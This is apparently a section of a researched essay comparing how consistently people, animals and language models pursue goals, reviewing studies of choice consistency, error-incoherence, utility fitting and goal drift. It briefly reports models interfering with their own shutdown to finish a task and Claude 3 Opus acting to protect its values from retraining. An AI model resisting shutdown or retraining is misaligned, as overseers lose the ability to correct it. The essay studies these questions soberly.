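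Of these people, 467 had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The correlation between scores on this test and consistency was 0.193. Roughly speaking, if we picked two people at random, the one who did better on the puzzles would also be the more consistent about 56 per cent of the time. Choi and colleagues mention that other researchers found a similar correlation, about 0.22, between IQ and a different measure of consistency.

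Households were also richer when a more consistent person managed their finances. Each additional standard deviation in the consistency score went with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, and this changed little after adjusting for income, education and attitudes to risk. The test therefore seems to measure something that matters outside the laboratory, though not necessarily intelligence.

A later study gives less reason to think that consistency is a general ability. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a similar test to 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain and compared the results with how consistently the same people had bought meat and vegetables over two years. The two scores were unrelated. About 77 per cent of the customers came close to maximising a utility function in the experiment, but only 23 per cent did in the supermarket.

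The customers also answered seven questions from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test made up of visual puzzles. After allowing for education, income, age, personality and other differences, Chen and colleagues found no significant link between the number of correct answers and consistency, either in the experiment or in the supermarket. But people who did better on Raven's test were less likely to make the mistake of putting more points into the account where points were more expensive. Both accounts had the same chance of paying out, so anyone who did this could have had a better gamble for the same money.

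The two studies used different tests of ability, and the Dutch correlation was not adjusted for education or income, so their results do not flatly contradict each other. Together they suggest that ability is at most weakly linked to consistency, and that it may do more to prevent mistakes than to make people's preferences consistent.

Some of the supermarket customers' inconsistency may have come from the seasons rather than from mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that customers' preferences shifted from meat towards vegetables in spring, compared with autumn and winter, and suggest that this may be because most vegetables are freshest then. A cook who buys what is in season will look less consistent than one who buys the same things all year, even if she has wanted good dinners all along.

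A high score can also come from a foolish rule. In the Dutch experiment, 29 people almost always put all their points into the same account. A person who did this every time, even when that account was the more expensive one, would score 1, because her choices would fit someone who cared only about that account. Choi and colleagues therefore treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for good decisions.

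Psychologists have also tested whether more intelligent people are less prone to the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to carry on with something because of time or money one can't get back. In 2008 Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported that the effect was about as common among American students with high scores on the SAT, a university entrance exam, as among those with lower scores. All the participants had done well enough in exams to get into university, so the effect might still vary across the whole range of ability.

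These experiments can't show whether intelligent people keep their final goals longer. The Dutch participants made all their choices in one session, and someone whose values changed completely every year could get a perfect score each year. To test Bostrom's prediction in people, psychologists would have to measure participants' ability, find out what they value for its own sake, and ask them again many years later. Even then the results would be hard to interpret. A clever student is more likely to leave home for a distant university, and if her values change there, the cause might be her new friends rather than her intelligence.

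### Mice that wait and worms that shop

If people resist changing course because they are clever enough to make plans, simpler animals might resist it less. Brian Sweis and colleagues (2018) tested mice, rats and people on similar tasks. The rodents moved between feeding sites with different flavours of food, and the people moved between galleries of short videos. At each one, they learned how long they would have to wait, decided whether to accept, and could still leave during the wait.

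In all three species, those that had already waited longer were more likely to stay, even when the time remaining was the same. An animal that cared only about the future would be equally likely to stay with ten seconds to go, whether it had waited two seconds or twenty. Time spent deciding whether to accept the offer did not make them more likely to stay. Mice and people behaved much alike in this respect, despite the difference in intelligence.

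Torben Ott and colleagues (2022) showed that this pattern can appear even if past waiting has no influence. Suppose that on half its visits a mouse badly wants the food and never leaves. On the other half it is only mildly interested and has an even chance of leaving in every five seconds. At the start of a visit, the mouse has a 75 per cent chance of staying for the next five seconds. After twenty seconds, most of the visits with mild interest have ended, so a mouse still waiting has a 97 per cent chance of staying for another five, even though waiting has not made any mouse more committed. The similarity between the species may therefore be real but not be evidence that they all honour sunk costs.

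Simple animals can also choose consistently. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, tested a worm with only 302 neurons much as economists test people. They offered it two kinds of bacteria, one more nutritious than the other, varied how plentiful each was, and used electrical recordings to measure how much of each it ate. The worm's choices met the conditions for maximising a utility function, and a function that economists often use for human shoppers fitted them well.

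Worms learn from experience which food is better for them, so their preferences are not fixed. Those that have lived on good food avoid mediocre food when they move to a new plate. Their choices can still be consistent after training. Katzen and colleagues stress that this kind of rationality is only consistency, and doesn't imply that the worm reasons.

Adding an inferior option can change how people and many animals choose between two better ones. Someone choosing between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby may be swayed by a third flat that is nearby but even more expensive, because it makes the second look like a bargain. Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt (2009) gave ant colonies a choice between two nest sites, each better than the other in some respect, and found that adding an inferior third site did not change the colonies' preferences. They suggested that this was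 because most of the ants visit only one site and so never compare them. The colony's decision emerges from how the ants recruit one another.

Takao Sasaki and Pratt later found that a poor third option swayed ants choosing alone but not colonies. This counts against any simple rule that less capable agents are more consistent, since a colony can do far more than one ant. Katzen and colleagues report some inconsistency in worms too. When earlier researchers offered worms pairs of attractive smells, most of the worms' preferences fitted a single ranking, but quite a few did not.

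### Why a worm may find consistency easier

Stanovich argued in 2013 that people break the rules of rational choice partly because they think about more than simpler animals do. The rules require an agent to ignore whatever is irrelevant to its choice, which is easier for a creature that notices very little. People consider the context of an offer, what their choice would imply about them, and whether they approve of their own desires.

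The economist Amartya Sen describes a guest who would like an apple but politely takes nothing because only one is left in the bowl. If there had been two, she would have taken one. Adding an apple seems to reverse her preference between having one and going without, which breaks a standard rule of consistency. Yet most people would think better of her than of a guest who took the last apple.

We can make the guest's choices consistent by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different options. This is reasonable here because her manners give us an independent reason to distinguish them. But if we allow a new description whenever someone seems inconsistent, nobody can ever break the rule, and we can explain any choice, just as the uncle could explain anything the student did. Stanovich's argument depends only on the claim that someone who cares about manners as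 well as apples is harder to fit into a simple ranking, so the guest need not be irrational.

This could help explain why the people in Sohl-Dickstein's survey judged more intelligent creatures to be less coherent. It could also explain why results from the supermarket differed so much from those in the laboratory, where the choices involve little except points and prices. But the cleverest people need not be the least consistent. The Dutch results weakly suggest that cleverer people are more consistent, perhaps because people who reason well can set irrelevant things aside when a task calls for it.

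Stanovich also emphasised that people have preferences about their preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish she didn't, which gives her a reason to try to get rid of the desire. A worm can come to prefer a different food after eating it, but there is no sign that it ever wishes it had other tastes, so it lacks that kind of reason to change. While the smoker is trying to give up, she may refuse a cigarette in the morning and buy a packet that evening. Her choices will look less consistent than the worm's, even if she never stops wanting to quit.

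## Whether more capable language models have steadier goals

A language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more of it, normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Researchers can therefore repeat a question as often as they like without earlier answers influencing later ones. Psychologists can't do this with people, who remember what they said. Researchers can also give the same test to small and large models from one family.

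Researchers have measured steadiness in language models in several ways. Some check whether a model gives the same answer when asked again, some check whether its stated preferences fit into a single ranking, and some give it a goal and see whether it sticks to that goal through a long task. None of these tests directly measures a final goal. A model can get the same sum right every time without wanting anything, and it can rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring any of them about. If it pursues a goal that a user gave it, it may do so only as a means of following instructions.

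### How much of a model's error is scatter

Bostrom expects final goals to become steadier as agents become more capable, whereas Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. To test the conjecture on language models, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the models' errors into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

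Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Kitchen scales that always read 3 grams too high have only bias. Scales that are right on average but give a different reading each time have only variance. Hägele and colleagues compare bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance to behaviour that serves no goal at all. They call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence":

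$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}}$$

This share can rise while the error itself falls. Suppose a cook replaces her old scales with better ones:

| Scales | Average reading is too high by | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 3 grams | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| New | 1 gram | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

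The new scales' readings scatter exactly as much as the old ones', but because their error is a fifth as large, their error-incoherence is five times as high. Similarly, a model whose error-incoherence rises may be no more erratic than before, because its consistent mistakes may simply have decreased faster than its random ones.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software problems, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question.

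Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning a model wrote out before it answered, partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. But when Hägele and colleagues divided the answers to each science question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence and about the same accuracy. They found the same for software problems when they compared attempts that took many actions with attempts that took few. Giving models a larger budget for reasoning, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

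In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed flat or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained very small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. This task had a single objective, and they could measure exactly how far each model ended up from it. Larger models got closer, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

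They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They make an exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing during training. In those cases, bias would come to dominate, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong objective more reliably.

### Two ways to be wrong once in nine

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) think that error-incoherence gives misleading results. They made up several sets of nine answers to a multiple-choice question and scored them with the code that Hägele and colleagues released.

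| Right answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 times | Once | Never | 1.000 |
| Once | 8 times | Never | 0.125 |
| 4 times | 3 times | Twice | 0.997 |
| 3 times | 3 times | 3 times | 0.940 |

The models in the first two rows depart from their usual answer equally often, but one gets the highest possible score and the other a very low one. If a model's usual answer is right, every mistake counts as scatter. As models improve, their usual answer is right on more questions, so the share can rise towards 1 even if they change their answers less often.

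Graham and colleagues then measured the original data in four other ways, including how often two answers to the same question differed. They looked at how three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, answered the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions. In Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the largest model had higher error-incoherence than the smallest, but by all four other measures, the largest model in every family was steadier than the smallest.

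This is a strong objection to the claim that larger models become less coherent on hard questions, but a much weaker one to the finding about long reasoning. Higher accuracy can raise error-incoherence, but the models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, and their longer answers to any one question were about as accurate as their shorter ones.

A model's answers may also vary for reasons other than incoherence. The question may be ambiguous, so that the model interprets it differently on different occasions. Graham and colleagues mention an experiment in which models often interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task. Other researchers found that the models mostly stopped interfering once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. The model may also be indifferent between the options, just as someone who doesn't care which tea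 she drinks may name a different one each day without contradicting herself.

Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions that they thought were clear and hard to be indifferent about. One asks whether it is all right to keep the cash from a lost wallet and post the wallet back to its owner. Another asks whether someone who has had four beers can drive home. They put each question 20 times to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Another model sorted the 20 answers into groups, putting two answers in different groups if nobody could sincerely hold both. If a fraction *pₖ* of the answers falls into group *k*, the effective number of positions is

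$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

This measure is 1 if all 20 answers agree and 2 if they split evenly between two positions. If 19 agree and one doesn't, it is about 1.22. The 16 models averaged about 1.06. All 20 answers agreed on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions, depending on the model.

Models fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrow set of examples did much worse. One that had learned to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions. When Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible descriptions of itself, while GPT-4.1, the model it was trained from, gave the same one every time. The fine-tuned model had also become worse at arithmetic, but other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves without losing any such ability. Adding an equal number of harmless examples to the training data restored consistency in the two cases tested.

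These results make it hard to describe today's leading models as erratic in general. But nearly all of those models score close to the best possible result, so the test provides little evidence about whether more capable ones are steadier. Many of the questions also have answers that developers train models to give. A model may always advise against driving after four beers because it has learned that answer, whether or not it has a goal about road safety. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of questions may favour the leading models, and that a good score doesn't prove that a model is coherent.

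### Preferences that fit a ranking

To look for something closer to a goal, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between possible outcomes. They used a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then tried to fit each model's choices with a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the model chooses *x* over *y* with probability

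$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ turns the difference into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. If *x* and *y* have average utilities of 2 and 1, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

This kind of function predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, where a model prefers one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three outcomes were circular. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

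Mazeika and colleagues also described to models futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes would reverse. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. This resembles the goal preservation that Bostrom predicts, but only in what the models said, and Mazeika and colleagues note that it doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values. Other researchers have found that some models, including Claude 3 Opus in 2024, act to protect their existing values from retraining. We can't tell from a few such cases whether the behaviour becomes more common as models become more capable.

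Another of their results fits the prediction of steady goals less well. They offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and a different sum after a delay of up to five years. The larger the model, the closer its choices came to the kind of discounting in the example where a takeaway looked better than lasagne at the shop door. Strotz's result implies that an agent that really weighed rewards this way would tend to abandon its plans as time passed, even if its choices at any one moment were consistent.

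If a model is indifferent between two outcomes, forcing it to choose can also make a very weak association look like a preference. Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between outcomes, and calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would give up about ten lives in the United States to save one in Japan. But Graham and colleagues point to a later experiment with a similar forced choice between nationalities. When the researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

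### More of a good thing

If a model would rather see a river cleaned than a museum built, it should also choose a more thoroughly cleaned river over the same museum. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. As the outcome improves, a model should never become less likely to choose it over the same alternative.

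On average, models passed this test in only 59.5 per cent of cases, even though they understood the ladders. When they compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time.

| Model | Passed without written reasoning | Passed with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (the smallest of the three GPT models) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
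| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The medium-sized GPT model did better than the largest. A model from another company did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning, despite having only 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). Reasoning helped all three GPT models a great deal, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

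The test is strict, because a single dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If dips at each of the six steps were independent, a chance of about 8 per cent per step would produce the average result. The test is also too lenient in one respect, because a model passes if it always rejects the ladder's outcome, however good that outcome becomes. Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest score, but its choices changed very little from the bottom of the ladders to the top, so some of that score may come from ignoring the improvements. Even so, the results make it doubtful that a model whose choices fit a utility function well has preferences that extend sensibly to new cases.

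Preferences also depend on what the model is doing when it states them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between any two settings. But about 61 per cent of the outcomes moved up or down significantly between at least two settings. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed much more. For the median pair, the highest rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

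The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, changed its preferences least from one setting to another, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed them most. In a school essay, Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other settings.

Five models are too few to establish a trend. A more capable model may also just be better at working out what each task calls for. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the models' preferences changed or only their predictions of what the user wanted. Either way, a developer who measured a model's values in one setting could be wrong about what it would do in another.

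### Preferences that don't motivate

People usually work harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models do the same. They first had the models choose between outcomes, and a single ranking for each model predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for checking. The models then wrote essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Each model wrote two entries for each task, one with an outcome it had ranked high at stake and one with an outcome it had ranked low. Three other models judged the entries without knowing which was which.

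| What Zhou and Ackerman compared | How often the judges preferred the first |
| --- | --- |
| A highly ranked outcome at stake, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort, against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", against calling it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause at stake, against no cause | 40.5% |

A result of 50 per cent would mean the judges saw no difference, and the result for the models' own preferences is too close to this to count as an effect. The models had room to improve, since they did better when Zhou and Ackerman told them to try harder. They also responded to what was at stake, since they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. They may have learned to avoid helping with harm without learning to work harder for the outcomes they rank highly. Their rankings could still affect other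 behaviour, but an agent that had those outcomes as final goals, and believed the competition was real, should have tried harder to win.

### Keeping to an assigned goal

Researchers can observe whether a model keeps a goal that someone else gives it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts, set the goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, news articles and emails from investors pushed the model towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The researchers ran each experiment 20 times, with a different random selection of these messages each time.

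They measured goal drift by how far such pressure reduced the proportion of its budget that a model put into the right stocks. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent was a drift of 0.2. Models with a plain instruction to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, while those with an instruction to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift in every model, especially the more capable ones. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest test for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

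Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025, running each version 10 times. They used a score that depends on what the fund holds at the time:

$$\text{Drift} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{\text{money in the right shares} - \text{money in the wrong shares}}{\text{total budget}}$$

A fund with 80 per cent in the right shares and 20 per cent in the wrong ones scores 0.2, and a fund holding only cash scores 0.5. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B all stayed at or very near zero throughout the 30 quarters. GPT-4o mini, an older model that Arike and colleagues had also tested, still drifted.

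This is the clearest sign that newer models hold on to an assigned goal better, but greater intelligence may not be the reason. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly train models to be consistent, for example by rewarding them for behaving the same way when only an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes.

The newer models' steadiness was also fragile. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters, until it had drifted, then gave another model the fund and the full record for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without written reasoning mostly continued to drift. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently went back to making profits. All of them took over from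 the same run of GPT-4o mini, so a different record might have had a stronger or weaker effect. In a simulated emergency room, they found that the effect of such a record depended heavily on the task.

Both groups of researchers also tested whether a means can turn into an end. They told models to pursue a temporary goal that would help with the real one, and then to switch to the real one. In Arike and colleagues' experiments, all four models drifted more the longer they had spent on the temporary goal. The newer models almost always noticed when it was time to switch. But they had more trouble when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had spent 32 quarters on the temporary goal and failed to switch back properly. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within 10 quarters. Most of the others invested new money in profitable companies but kept the low-emission shares they had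 inherited. Some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini returned reliably to its goal after a takeover only when it was told explicitly in the system prompt that its budget included the shares it already held.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from making profits to reducing emissions after 15 quarters. Models that kept their first goal failed this test. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, while Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept pursuing profits without reasoning, but usually switched if it could reason first.

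GPT-5.1 kept pursuing profit through 30 quarters of hostile emails, but gave it up as soon as its instructions changed. Omohundro's chess robot would have tried to keep its old goal. GPT-5.1's stable trait seems more like a tendency to follow the system prompt than a desire for profit. But that tendency doesn't explain all the differences between models. When Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and had a user ask for the other, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model except the two from the GPT-5 family. Yet it was one of the models that kept making profits after the system prompt told them to reduce emissions.
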